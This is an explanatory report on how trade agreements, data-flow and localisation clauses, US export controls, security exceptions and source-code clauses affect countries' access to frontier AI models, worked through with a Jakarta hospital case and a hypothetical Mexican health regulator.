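# Digital trade rules and access to frontier AI models

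## What has to cross a border before a country can use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models available at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, make these models, so people in most other countries can use one only if something reaches them from abroad. Governments affect this through three kinds of instrument. Trade agreements are treaties in which states promise to keep their markets open to each other's goods and services. Technology deals are narrower arrangements between governments about chips, data centres or AI services. Export controls are national rules that require a company to get a government licence before it sends specified goods, software or technology to a foreign person or place. Which of these matters depends on what has to cross the border.

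### Three routes to a model

One route is to import the specialised chips that AI needs and use them to train a model at home or run an existing one. US export rules still apply to American chips after they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on civilian exports. The regulations cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located", according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A dealer who resells an American chip from Singapore to Jakarta is making what the regulations call a reexport, and may need an American licence.

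Another route is to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model on their own computers. Developers of open-weight models put the weights online for anyone to download, and the US regulations generally don't control software published this way. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell only the use of the model. A country that obtains weights still has to buy or rent the chips to run the model.

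Remote access means using a model or a chip over a network without possessing it. It requires the least from the user, who needs only a connection, an account and a way to pay. It also gives the user the least control, since the provider, or a government with authority over the provider, can end the service at any moment. Closed models are normally available only this way. Remote access can also replace buying chips, because a small company can rent computing power from a cloud provider and train a model on it, a benefit that *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Next Generation*, by the law firm White & Case, points out.

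### One query from Jakarta

Suppose a doctor at a hospital in Jakarta wants a second opinion on a difficult case. The hospital subscribes to a closed model that an American company runs in a data centre in the United States. The doctor types in the patient's history, the query travels to the data centre, and an answer comes back a few seconds later.

The company first has to accept the hospital as a customer. If it declines for reasons of its own, trade law is unlikely to help. The main treaty on services trade, the *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1994), has bound the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995. It applies to "measures by Members", meaning the acts of governments.

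The Indonesian government has the most control over the next step, when the patient's history leaves the country. Under the Health Law of 2023, providers of health information systems must process health data in Indonesia, apart from limited activities abroad that the authorities permit, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Personal Data Protection and Healthcare Services in Indonesia* (2023). This seems to cover a hospital that runs its own records system. Under a 2022 health ministry regulation, a hospital that shares the management of its electronic records with an outside operator must choose one with a data storage facility in Indonesia, according to the World Law Group (2022). A storage rule might still allow a copy to be sent abroad for processing, but a processing rule mostly does not.

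The hospital must also satisfy the general law on personal data. Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates* (2026) describes the rules for transfers abroad in the implementing regulation of July 2026. The hospital can send data to a country on an official list of those with adequate protection. Otherwise, it can rely on safeguards such as standard contract clauses. Patient consent is a fallback for one-off transfers involving few people, so it is poorly suited to a hospital that consults a model every day. Both the list and the standard clauses must come from a data protection authority that Indonesia had not yet set up when the regulation appeared. Penalties still begin on 16 January 2027, with fines of up to 2% of annual revenue. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, Indonesia's Constitutional Court has held that the sender must check the destination's standards itself, but with the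 authority's active involvement.

Indonesia and the United States signed a trade agreement on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, 2026), in which Indonesia undertook to recognise the United States as having adequate data protection (Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, 2026). The July regulation left the matter open, according to The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026). Putting the United States on the list would settle the question under the general rule on personal data, but it is not obvious that it would override the Health Law's requirement for processing in Indonesia.

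Once the query reaches the data centre, the company's chips run the model on it and produce an answer. Nothing crosses a border in this step, since the chips and the weights stay in the United States. But the company is on American soil, so the US government could order it not to serve this customer. (Whether serving a foreign user over a network counts as an "export" in American law is a question with its own history.) The answer then travels to Jakarta. The US government could forbid the company to send it, and the Indonesian government could block the service or tell hospitals not to rely on it.

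If Indonesia keeps its rule and the American company responds by installing the model in a data centre near Jakarta, the patient's history stays in the country. But the weights and chips then have to be imported, and either may require an American licence. A rule that gives Indonesia more control over its patients' data can therefore make the hospital more dependent on US government decisions. Running an open-weight model in the same data centre avoids the licensing problem for weights, but the chips still have to be imported.

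Other countries face this trade-off too. Data localisation measures are rules that keep data or its processing inside a country, and they range from requiring a local copy to banning transfers outright. White & Case cite an estimate that the number of these measures worldwide more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, to 144.

### What a trade commitment restrains

A trade commitment is a state's promise about how its laws will treat foreign goods, services or companies. GATS divides trade in services into four "modes", which the WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013) explains. In cross-border supply, the service itself travels, as when a doctor gives medical advice over a telecommunications link. In consumption abroad, the customer travels. In commercial presence, the foreign company opens a local branch or subsidiary, and in the fourth mode, a foreign professional comes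 in person. The US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* illustrates cross-border supply with an American architect working for a client overseas. A model in an American data centre that answers a doctor in Jakarta also fits this category.

Some GATS duties apply to almost all services. The main one is most-favoured-nation treatment, which requires a state to treat services and suppliers from every WTO member no worse than like ones from any other country. If Indonesia admits a Japanese company's model, it cannot shut out a comparable American one unless an exception or exemption covers the difference in treatment.

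Other duties, including national treatment and market access, apply only in sectors that a state lists in its schedule of commitments. National treatment means treating foreign services and suppliers no worse than domestic ones. Market access means not imposing certain limits, such as a quota on the number of suppliers or a cap on the value of their sales. In its schedule, a state can restrict either commitment to particular modes of supply or attach conditions to it.

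WTO members' schedules of services commitments leave large gaps. Adlung's *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2014), a WTO working paper, estimates that the average member made commitments in no more than a third of the roughly 160 service sectors, though developed countries listed about two-thirds. In a sample of listed sectors, about a third of the entries for cross-border supply left the government entirely free to restrict trade, while almost none of the entries for commercial presence did. So a foreign company with a data centre in the user's country often has firmer treaty protection than one that serves the same user from its home country.

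A WTO panel ruled that a state's full commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including mail, telephone and the internet, unless its schedule provides otherwise. White & Case infer that a state with such a commitment may breach it by blocking the data transfers needed to supply the service. The state can defend the block under exceptions for privacy and health, provided that it does not discriminate arbitrarily or use them as cover for protecting local firms. A security exception also lets a state depart from its commitments to protect its essential security interests. More recent agreements add data-flow clauses, which commit states not to prohibit or restrict business transfers of information across borders.

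Most of these duties fall on the country that receives the service. In the Jakarta case, they affect whether Indonesia may keep the patient's history at home, favour a local model or block a foreign one. They constrain the United States much less, as Adlung's paper explains. For goods, the WTO's older treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, prohibits most bans and quotas on exports as well as on imports. GATS has no equivalent rule. A government may restrict what its own companies supply to foreigners even in a sector where it has made full commitments, because those commitments protect other countries' suppliers. Most-favoured-nation treatment also protects foreign sellers, not foreign buyers, so under GATS the United States could let its companies serve Japan and forbid them to serve Indonesia.

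The route therefore matters in law as well as in practice. A ban on shipping chips restricts trade in goods, so the exporting state needs an exception to justify it, but a ban on American companies answering queries from abroad may not break any GATS rule and so may not need an exception.

However, in disputes over Mexican telecommunications and Chinese card payments, WTO panels reasoned that a commitment on commercial presence also covers what a foreign-owned company sells abroad from its base in the host country. By that logic, a Japanese-owned company running a model from an American data centre might have grounds to object if the United States capped its foreign sales, but an American-owned company would not. Adlung's paper is one scholar's reading, not an official WTO position, but it follows the treaty's text closely and is consistent with both panel rulings. Adlung also found no entry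 in the schedules in which a state had reserved a right to restrict service exports, apparently because no state had thought it necessary.

Trade commitments can still help considerably in the user's country. According to eTrade for all, the WTO's World Trade Report 2025 argued that updated GATS commitments could make AI more inclusive and affordable. That is plausible where the importing country's own regulation is the obstacle. But if the supplier's government blocks the export, the importing country can't get the model even by opening its market completely.

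### What an export licence restrains

An export control binds the supplier. An item is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations if BIS has authority over it, but many such items need no licence. A licence is needed only when another part of the regulations requires one, for example because of the item's destination or recipient. The company then has to apply to BIS and wait for a decision. If it ships without permission, it breaks American law, whatever trade agreement the buyer's country has signed. The first part of the regulations' definition of an export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States".

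US export controls also cover some transfers that never leave the country. If an American company shows controlled source code to an Indonesian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to Indonesia, informally called a "deemed export" in BIS's *Deemed Exports*. Letting the engineer look at the code or discussing controlled technology with them is enough. According to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same material to the engineer's home country. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are exempt. The rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs directly. Because the rule depends on who receives the material, two colleagues in the same office can have different legal rights to see the same file.

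The *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) covers both digital trade and export controls. Indonesia "shall" refrain from measures that discriminate against American digital services and "shall" ensure that data can move across "trusted borders" with appropriate protection. It must also align with American export controls. If the United States judges that Indonesia is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when administering those controls, but this provision does not oblige it to approve a licence. The agreement takes effect 90 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their domestic procedures, or on another date they choose.

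### Data for training and data in use

Debates about AI and data flows often treat two movements of data as one. Developers collect text, images and records, some of them from abroad, to train a model. Later, users send data to the finished model to get an answer, as the Jakarta hospital does. White & Case mention both when they argue that restricting transfers could slow AI development by limiting developers' access to training data and to commercial services such as cloud computing.

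*Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI*, a proposal by Tim Hwang and Joshua Levine from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, deals only with training. Published on rebuilding.tech, it observes that developers have already used most public data and now want high-quality private datasets. It urges American trade negotiators to secure foreign health, scientific and industrial data for training, where possible on terms that exclude rivals such as China. If Indonesia signed such a deal, its hospital records might help an American company build a better model, but the deal would not by itself entitle Indonesian hospitals to use that model.

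A country that contributes no training data can still use a finished model, provided that its users' queries can get out and the answers can get back in. Training data affects how well a model handles Indonesian, say, or diseases common in Java. That matters a great deal to a doctor there, but it doesn't determine whether she can use the model. Queries can also become training data, because a provider that keeps them may train on them later, and a government could in principle refuse to hand over training data until it was promised access in return. Without such a bargain, access to a closed model depends on whether users can send their queries abroad and whether the supplier is free to answer.

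## Trade agreements acquire rules on data flows and cloud services, 1995 to 2022

A hospital can use a closed model hosted abroad only if its own government lets the query leave the country. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) partly addresses this, but its negotiators finished in 1994, when hardly anyone bought services over the internet. Later agreements cover data flows directly, and most of the debate about them concerns the exceptions, which determine how much control over data a government has given up.

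### Computer services in the GATS schedules

Most GATS members based their schedules on a list of service sectors that the secretariat of the WTO's predecessor compiled in 1991. The list's heading "computer and related services" covers software, data processing, databases, advice on installing hardware, and a category for other computer services.

Data processing comes closest to what a frontier model does. The customer sends data, the supplier's computers work on it, and a result comes back. The age of the list probably doesn't matter, because in 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, which then heard appeals from panels, held that China's promise on distributing sound recordings extended to music sold over the internet. It reasoned that what a schedule's words cover can change over time if the words are general enough.

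Under WTO case law, a service belongs to only one sector. Under some EU trade agreements, such as the one with South Korea, hosting an application is a computer service, but a bank that serves its customers through the application is still supplying banking. By the same logic, plain access to a general-purpose model would count as a computer service, while a product that reads scans and proposes diagnoses might count as a medical one. States promised far less in health than in computing. No WTO panel appears to have decided the point. Maciel (2026) explains in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, written for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian think tank, that WTO members still disagree about how to classify new services.

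If a state's commitment covers an AI model, blocking the data that the service needs may breach it. A complete ban is the easiest to challenge. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body treated an American ban on remote gambling as a quota of zero, so a law that kept every foreign model out of hospitals would probably break a full market-access commitment. A law that admitted foreign models but required the patient's consent for each transfer of data would be much harder to challenge, because it sets no quota and can apply to local companies too.

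### The data-flow clause and the localisation ban

States sought firmer rules outside the WTO. According to Maciel, the United States and Jordan included a non-binding provision on information flows in their 2000 agreement, and Mexico and Panama agreed to the first binding one in 2014. By September 2025, 74 of the 477 agreements in a University of Lucerne database had provisions on data flows, and 44 had rules on localisation.

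The most influential text came out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve Pacific states signed in 2016. The United States had pushed for its digital rules but withdrew in January 2017. The other eleven kept those rules and put them into force in 2018 as part of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). The Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website, provides the chapter in English and Chinese under the title *Electronic Commerce*.

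Article 14.11 of CPTPP, the data-flow clause, requires each party to allow information, including personal information, to cross its border electronically when the transfer serves the business of a "covered person". Article 14.13, the localisation ban, bars a party from making a covered person use or install computing facilities on the party's territory as a condition of doing business there. Computing facilities are servers and storage devices that process or store information for commercial use, so a cloud provider's data centre qualifies.

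The United States, Mexico and Canada adopted stricter rules than CPTPP's in USMCA, which replaced their older free trade agreement in 2020. Article 19.11 of the digital trade chapter, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), forbids parties to "prohibit or restrict" data transfers. Article 19.12 repeats the localisation ban but omits the exception CPTPP allows.

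Both clauses affect access to models. The data-flow clause protects the transfer of a user's query across the border. The localisation ban lets a provider serve the country from its home data centre, which avoids the licensing problem that local processing created in the Jakarta case.

The phrase "covered person" limits who benefits. In both agreements it means investors and service suppliers of the parties, along with their investments, and it excludes most financial companies. The United States is not in CPTPP, so an American AI company can't rely on that agreement in its own name to reach patients in Vietnam. But the clause does not restrict where the data may go. If a Japanese company runs clinics in Vietnam and wants to use an American model, the transfer serves the Japanese company's business, and Vietnam should in principle allow it. Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026), in *The Digital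 Trade Data Heist*, a paper that the South Centre published, read the USMCA clause the same way and object to it for that reason. (The South Centre is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The paper gives the views of its three authors only.)

Unlike GATS, the data-flow clause restrains the supplier's government as well as the user's. If the United States ordered a company to stop sending a model's answers to clinics in Canada, the order would, on the face of article 19.11, restrict a transfer made for business. Of the trade rules discussed so far, this clause comes closest to requiring the supplier's government not to interfere with access. Its weakness is the security exception, discussed below.

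### A health ministry tests the exception

Every binding data-flow clause has an exception for public policy, and the wording of that exception decides most practical cases. In a hypothetical example, Mexico's health ministry bars hospitals and clinics from sending patient data to AI services that run abroad. An American company loses its Mexican customers, and the US government brings a case under USMCA.

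The chapter does not cover government procurement, or information that a government holds or processes, or that others hold or process on its behalf. It therefore does not limit what the ministry does with the records of public hospitals. CPTPP has the same exclusions. In a country where the state treats most patients, the clause protects access for only a minority of them.

For private clinics, the ban clearly restricts transfers, so Mexico must justify it, first by showing that the ban pursues a legitimate public policy objective. Neither USMCA nor CPTPP lists which objectives qualify, but patient privacy easily would.

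Mexico must then show that the ban is "necessary" to achieve its objective. This word isn't in CPTPP's opening sentence, although a similar test appears later. Maciel notes that most agreements don't make clear whether WTO case law applies when they use WTO wording, but a panel would probably consult it anyway. WTO panels consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. They then ask whether the complaining state can name a less restrictive alternative that is reasonably available and protects people just as well.

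The right measure depends on what the ministry fears. If it fears that the provider will keep the records and train on them, a contract that forbids this, with audits and penalties, might be enough. If it fears that American authorities will demand the records, keeping the servers in Mexico offers limited protection, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets those authorities demand data from companies under their jurisdiction wherever it is stored. A ban on providers under US jurisdiction would address that fear. If it fears that the model will give bad medical advice, a data rule is the wrong tool. The ministry could instead require approval for medical software, foreign or domestic, without restricting data transfers.

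The measure must also not amount to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. A panel would look at how the ministry behaves in similar cases. The ministry's case would be weaker if it had never objected to clinics sending scans to radiologists abroad or records to foreign insurers, or if it had announced the ban in the same week as a state-backed medical model. Maciel reports that states defending their measures at the WTO often prove necessity and then fail this test, so a ministry may gain more from being consistent than from having a very good reason.

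Last, the restriction must not go further than the objective needs. USMCA uses the word "necessary" and CPTPP uses "required", and it is unclear whether the difference would change a result. A ban on sending names and full histories might be allowed, but one that also covered anonymised scans probably wouldn't be.

USMCA adds a condition that CPTPP lacks. Under a footnote to article 19.11, a measure fails if it treats data transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and this puts suppliers from another party at a competitive disadvantage. A rule based on where a service runs comes close to failing by definition. Mexico could argue that it uses location as a proxy for whether its regulator can inspect the provider, but this is a difficult argument if the regulator has never asked to inspect any provider.

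The ministry would do better to rewrite the rule. It could let clinics use any AI service whose provider deletes queries, does not train on them, accepts audits and receives no names, and apply the same conditions to Mexican companies. That version would probably comply with both agreements and give patients most of the same protection. It would also keep the model available, which is roughly the clause's purpose.

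If the ministry instead ordered providers to run their models on servers in Mexico, it would have no public-policy exception to use under article 19.12, because the article contains none. It could still use the general exceptions in article 32.1 of USMCA, which incorporate those of GATS, including the ones for health and for enforcing privacy laws. It would then have to meet the older WTO tests, which defendants have usually failed.

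A CPTPP country has an extra defence for the same ban. Article 14.2 exempts measures that a party has reserved in its lists of exceptions for services and investment, so a state that reserved its health sector there may not be bound by the data-flow clause at all.

### Five models compared

The EU has followed a different approach, partly because it treats data protection as a fundamental right. Its *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore, signed in May 2025, is a recent example. Article 5 contains a closed list of forbidden restrictions. Neither side may require local computing facilities or local storage or processing, ban storage or processing in the other's territory, make transfers depend on local facilities, or block data from coming in. The article also forbids requirements that facilities be certified in the country, which a government could use to favour local cloud companies.

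The agreement allows any restriction that is not on its list. If the EU barred companies from processing data in the United States but let them use Singapore, Japan or anywhere else, the ban would not obviously violate any of these prohibitions. The agreement therefore protects models hosted in Europe or Singapore more than those hosted in America.

Two provisions give governments extra room. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as a legitimate objective, so a state that restricts data flows to keep AI safe does not have to show that its aim is legitimate, though it must still meet the other conditions. Article 6(11) lets each side adopt whatever personal-data rules "it deems appropriate", provided that its law offers some generally available way to transfer data. The hypothetical ban would fail this requirement if it left private clinics no lawful way to send data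 abroad, but a system of approved countries and standard contracts would meet it.

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which took effect in 2022, includes China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, including Indonesia. Article 12.15, which the NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023) sets beside the CPTPP text, forbids parties to prevent cross-border data transfers for business. But a party may adopt any measure that "it considers necessary" for a legitimate objective, and under a footnote the party imposing the restriction decides what is necessary. The only other condition concerns discrimination. A party can also restrict transfers to protect its essential security interests, and other parties may not dispute this. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar received at least five years before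 the duty applied to them, and Vietnam received five. Article 12.17 excludes the whole electronic commerce chapter from the agreement's dispute settlement system.

If Indonesia requires the Jakarta hospital's data to be processed locally, RCEP gives a Japanese or Chinese provider little basis to object. An American provider has no rights under RCEP.

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in 2020. In its article on AI, the parties undertake to promote frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible use. On data, however, the parties only "affirm their level of commitments" in the 2020 text published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, which then quotes the CPTPP clauses. All three had signed CPTPP, so this added no new commitments between them. An annex excludes both data articles from dispute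 settlement.

| Agreement | Is the duty binding? | Who judges necessity? | Can another state enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA (in force 2020) | Yes, for data flows and localisation | A panel, under the strictest wording | Yes |
| CPTPP (in force 2018) | Yes, for data flows and localisation | A panel, under slightly looser wording | Yes |
| EU–Singapore (signed 2025) | Yes, against a closed list of restrictions | A panel, except that each side judges its own personal-data rules | Yes, through the 2018 free trade agreement's procedure |
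| RCEP (in force 2022) | Yes, with wide exceptions | The state that imposes the restriction | No |
| DEPA (2020 text) | No new duty, only an affirmation of existing ones | No tribunal can rule on it | No |

Only governments can enforce these clauses, so a clinic or an AI company has to persuade its government to act. No panel appears to have ruled on a data-flow clause in any of the five agreements, so all predictions about the exceptions, including those above, are extrapolations from WTO cases on other subjects.

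Binding duties also correspond poorly to where suppliers are based. According to Rangel and colleagues, the United States has accepted broad, binding limits on its own data rules in only two agreements, USMCA and a digital trade agreement with Japan. Most countries whose people use American models have no comparable commitment from the United States.

### How far a panel can review a security claim

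The security exception in GATS, article XIV *bis*, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to services that supply a military establishment, relates to nuclear materials, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph covers duties under the United Nations Charter. The older treaty on goods has a very similar article.

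The WTO was more than two decades old when a panel first ruled on what "it considers" means, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (April 2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the security exception in the goods treaty and argued that the panel could not review that claim. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed.

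The panel disagreed with both. It held that the words "which it considers" let the state judge whether its action is necessary, but not whether one of the listed situations exists. A panel decides whether there is a war or an emergency, and whether the state acted during it. The panel described an emergency as, roughly, armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify.

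The state has wide freedom to define its essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely it must explain what it is protecting. The measure must also have some plausible connection with that interest. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had been in a state of emergency since 2014 and that the transit restrictions were not implausible as a means of protection. Russia won, and neither side appealed.

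Later panels applied the same approach to the United States. In December 2022, they ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium had not been imposed in time of war or other emergency, and reached a similar conclusion about an American rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. The United States rejected the reasoning and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had been blocking appointments. The appeals could not be heard, so the rulings never took legal effect. In practice, a WTO panel may review a security claim, but a state that loses can keep the ruling from binding it by appealing.

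USMCA avoids the problem because article 32.2 lets a party apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its own essential security interests, without listing war, military supplies or nuclear materials. That list was the part of the test that the 2019 panel reviewed most strictly. A panel might still ask whether the government acted in good faith, since the 2019 panel derived that duty from general treaty law, but the United States would deny that a panel can review even this. CPTPP has almost the same wording.

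USMCA's article 19.11 is among the strongest promises not to block data, but article 32.2 gives governments some of the widest permission to break such a promise. Article 32.2 will usually matter more to foreign users of American models. This became a practical concern in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models.

### Whether the clauses increased trade

*The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a study by Sisto and van der Marel published by the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, uses trade statistics to examine whether these provisions had any effect. PTAs are preferential trade agreements, in which a group of countries give each other better terms than they give everyone else.

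They selected 22 types of provision in the Lucerne database that they judged relevant to AI. These provisions cover customs duties on electronic transmissions, data protection, data flows and localisation, intellectual property, and newer subjects such as data innovation, but few mention AI. The selection included 537 provisions in 137 agreements, and about 60% of the provisions were binding. For each pair of countries and each year, they calculated a "depth" score between 0 and 1, which rises with the number of provisions in force.

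The study chose its sectors using a 2021 Eurostat survey of European firms, which gave the share of firms in each industry that used at least one AI technology, such as text mining or image recognition. The study kept the industries at or above the median and combined these with OECD data on trade in goods and services from 1995 to 2020.

The estimation used a gravity model, the standard tool for this kind of question. In its simplest form, the model predicts that two countries trade more if they are large and close together. This version adds separate terms for each exporter in each year, each importer in each year and each pair of countries, plus a time trend for each pair. These terms account for most other explanations, such as Japan and Australia already trading heavily before they signed an agreement. The model then tests whether trade between two countries rose above its own trend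 when their agreement became deeper.

Trade in the AI-intensive sectors was about 13.2% higher with binding provisions and 11.8% higher with non-binding ones. The 13.2% figure applies to an agreement with a depth of 1, the top of a scale that starts at 0. It combines a coefficient of 0.150 on depth with one of −0.026 on having such an agreement at all, since exp(0.150 − 0.026) is 1.132. By the same calculation, an agreement with a depth of 0.5 would be associated with about 5% more trade.

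The evidence for these headline numbers is fairly weak. Both are significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. They held up in data at four-year intervals but lost significance when lagged effects were added. Pooling all sectors gave stronger statistical results, with effects of about 12.5% to 13.5% for binding provisions and 8.5% for non-binding ones.

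Binding provisions on customs duties and data protection had a significant effect, but for data flows only non-binding provisions did. Sisto and van der Marel suggest that governments cooperate more easily through non-binding language where regulation is still developing. Another possible explanation is that countries sign non-binding data provisions with partners whose digital trade is already speeding up, which a linear trend would not fully control for.

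The lack of a measured effect from binding data-flow clauses is weak evidence about whether they affect trade, because the data end in 2020, too early for much effect to appear. By the end of that year, CPTPP had been in force for two years among its first members and USMCA for six months, and RCEP had not yet taken effect.

The study can show almost nothing about access to frontier models, which it was not designed to measure. Its data end two years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its "AI-intensive" sectors include real estate, administrative services, and wood and paper products, because the measure is based on which industries use AI, not which sell it. Total exports from those industries are weak evidence of whether a hospital can buy a subscription to a model. The dependent variable is the value of trade, so it does not capture services that providers withhold from a country.

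### Critics and defenders

Rangel and colleagues think that the USMCA model leaves governments too little room to regulate. They object to its blanket ban on restricting data transfers, to the ban's reach beyond the three signatories, and to an exception that uses WTO language. They report that governments relying on that language to defend a policy at the WTO failed in 46 of 48 attempts. They find that an agreement among the Mercosur countries of South America and the EU–New Zealand agreement both leave governments more room. They also point out that the United States has begun restricting data transfers itself. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits the transfer of Americans' bulk sensitive data to countries such as China, and a 2023 California law requires some medical records on reproductive and gender-affirming care to stay in the state.

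The figure of 46 out of 48 covers only policies that another government chose to challenge. By the paper's own count, 162 countries have data protection laws, and about three-quarters of all countries put conditions on transfers abroad. Hardly any of these rules have faced a trade case. The critics' better argument is that officials may drop a rule because they fear a dispute, but this effect is hard to measure because it leaves no record. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*, an academic chapter, makes the related argument that Canada's commitments under the two agreements could undo data protection policies that the federal government may want later.

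The paper is less persuasive on national security. It argues that the exceptions would not protect such American measures, yet article 32.2 of USMCA gives the Justice Department's rule about as much protection as a treaty can. The California law, which closely resembles the hypothetical Mexican ban, is more open to challenge, because a state legislature's effort to keep medical records from other American states is hard to describe as essential security.

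Defenders of the rules reply that open data flows make digital services available in the first place. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours liberal digital trade rules, asked the US government in its *Comments to USTR Regarding the Trade Agreement* (2025) to renew USMCA and use it as the template for later digital agreements. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a regional policy network, wants to go further with CPTPP by turning the agreement's electronic commerce chapter into a digital economy chapter that covers cloud computing and AI governance (PECC, 2025).

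Maciel's analysis gives the defenders a stronger argument than a general appeal to openness. When transfers become difficult, companies decide whether the market is worth a local data centre. Strict European rules helped to bring large data centres to Ireland, but in a smaller or poorer market, Maciel notes, companies may limit the service or leave. A localisation rule would then do the most harm in the countries with the least to offer a provider, and their users would be the first to lose access to a model. The critics are right that a government must be able to protect its patients, but a small country that does so with a localisation rule should expect to lose some services.

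In July 2026 the United States announced that it would not extend USMCA in its current form, according to ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), which urges the United States, Mexico and Canada to use the agreement's joint review to strengthen its digital chapter. The announcement did not end the agreement. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026), maintained by the trade-compliance association ICPA, found no legally effective change to the digital rules as of 18 October 2026.

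## The dispute over source code and AI oversight, 2023 to 2026

The agreements that protect data flows often protect source code too. Source code is the text programmers write, which other software turns into a running program. A source-code clause stops a government from requiring foreign companies to hand over their code before they can sell in its market. Negotiators wrote these clauses to protect trade secrets, but since 2023 the dispute over them has mostly been about AI. A regulator may want to examine a foreign model before hospitals or banks rely on it. If it can't, the government has to trust the developer or keep the model out.

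### What the clause forbids

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP bars member governments from requiring access to source code, or its transfer, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person or company from another member country. The article covers only mass-market software and products that contain it, and it excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A government may still require a company to modify its code to comply with the law.

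The source code ban in Article 19.16 of USMCA, unlike CPTPP's, also covers custom-built software and software that runs a power grid. It extends to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", and the chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" that solves a problem or produces a result. However, USMCA has an exception, which CPTPP lacks, that lets a regulator or court order a company to hand over code or an algorithm for a specific inspection, examination, investigation or court case, or to enforce the law against a particular company, as long as there are safeguards against leaks.

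*Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) traces the clause to complaints, many of them about China, that governments were forcing foreign companies to hand over technology as a condition of doing business. In *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2015), the Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal advice to free-software projects, suggested that the clause came from a Japanese proposal with nearly the same wording in another negotiation. The center thought other governments accepted the wording because they didn't expect the problem to arise.

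It is doubtful that the clause gives anyone much protection. In *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that the governments that force disclosure have not signed treaties containing the clause. Companies also normally can't invoke it themselves, whereas they can sue under trade-secret law. According to Irion, defenders reply that the clause sets a standard for future partners to meet. That reply has some force, since China applied to join CPTPP in 2021 and would have to accept article 14.17.

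The source-code clause protects only owners from another member country, so an American developer can't use the CPTPP version unless a subsidiary in a member country owns the software. RCEP has no source-code clause, so it doesn't give Chinese developers this protection. American models are protected mainly by USMCA, by the 2019 US-Japan digital trade agreement, which largely repeats the USMCA text, and by promises in some of the bilateral deals the United States has made since 2025.

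### Three demands from a safety regulator

Suppose Mexico created an AI safety regulator and required its approval before private hospitals could use a frontier model from an American company.

The regulator might start by asking to test the model through its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it queries and receive answers. Testers could submit thousands of questions about drug doses and score the replies. Both agreements seem to allow this, because the testers see only what a paying customer sees. Irion disagrees, arguing that an API is itself written in source code, so a law that requires access to it conflicts with the clause. Jones and colleagues, who include Irion, also think a tribunal could reasonably read the clause this way, and they recommend that future treaties exclude APIs by name.

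Their objection is weak for ordinary testing, since people can use a program without seeing its code. It is stronger if the regulator wants the developer to build a special interface, such as one that exposes the model's internal calculations. Even then, the regulator receives data about how the model behaves, and the code stays with the company. The clause doesn't affect voluntary tests, because it applies only when a government requires access. Jones and colleagues think that Britain's experience with voluntary access shows the need for a legal duty.

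The regulator might next ask to inspect the weights. Testing through an API shows only how the model answers the questions the testers thought of. With the weights, testers can study what happens inside the model, or retrain it to remove its refusals and see what it can do without safeguards.

Neither agreement mentions weights or defines source code. Weights are not written in a programming language, so the most natural reading is that they are not source code. But Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition of the term and that some people use "code" to include machine-learning models. They therefore think a tribunal might extend the clause even to training data.

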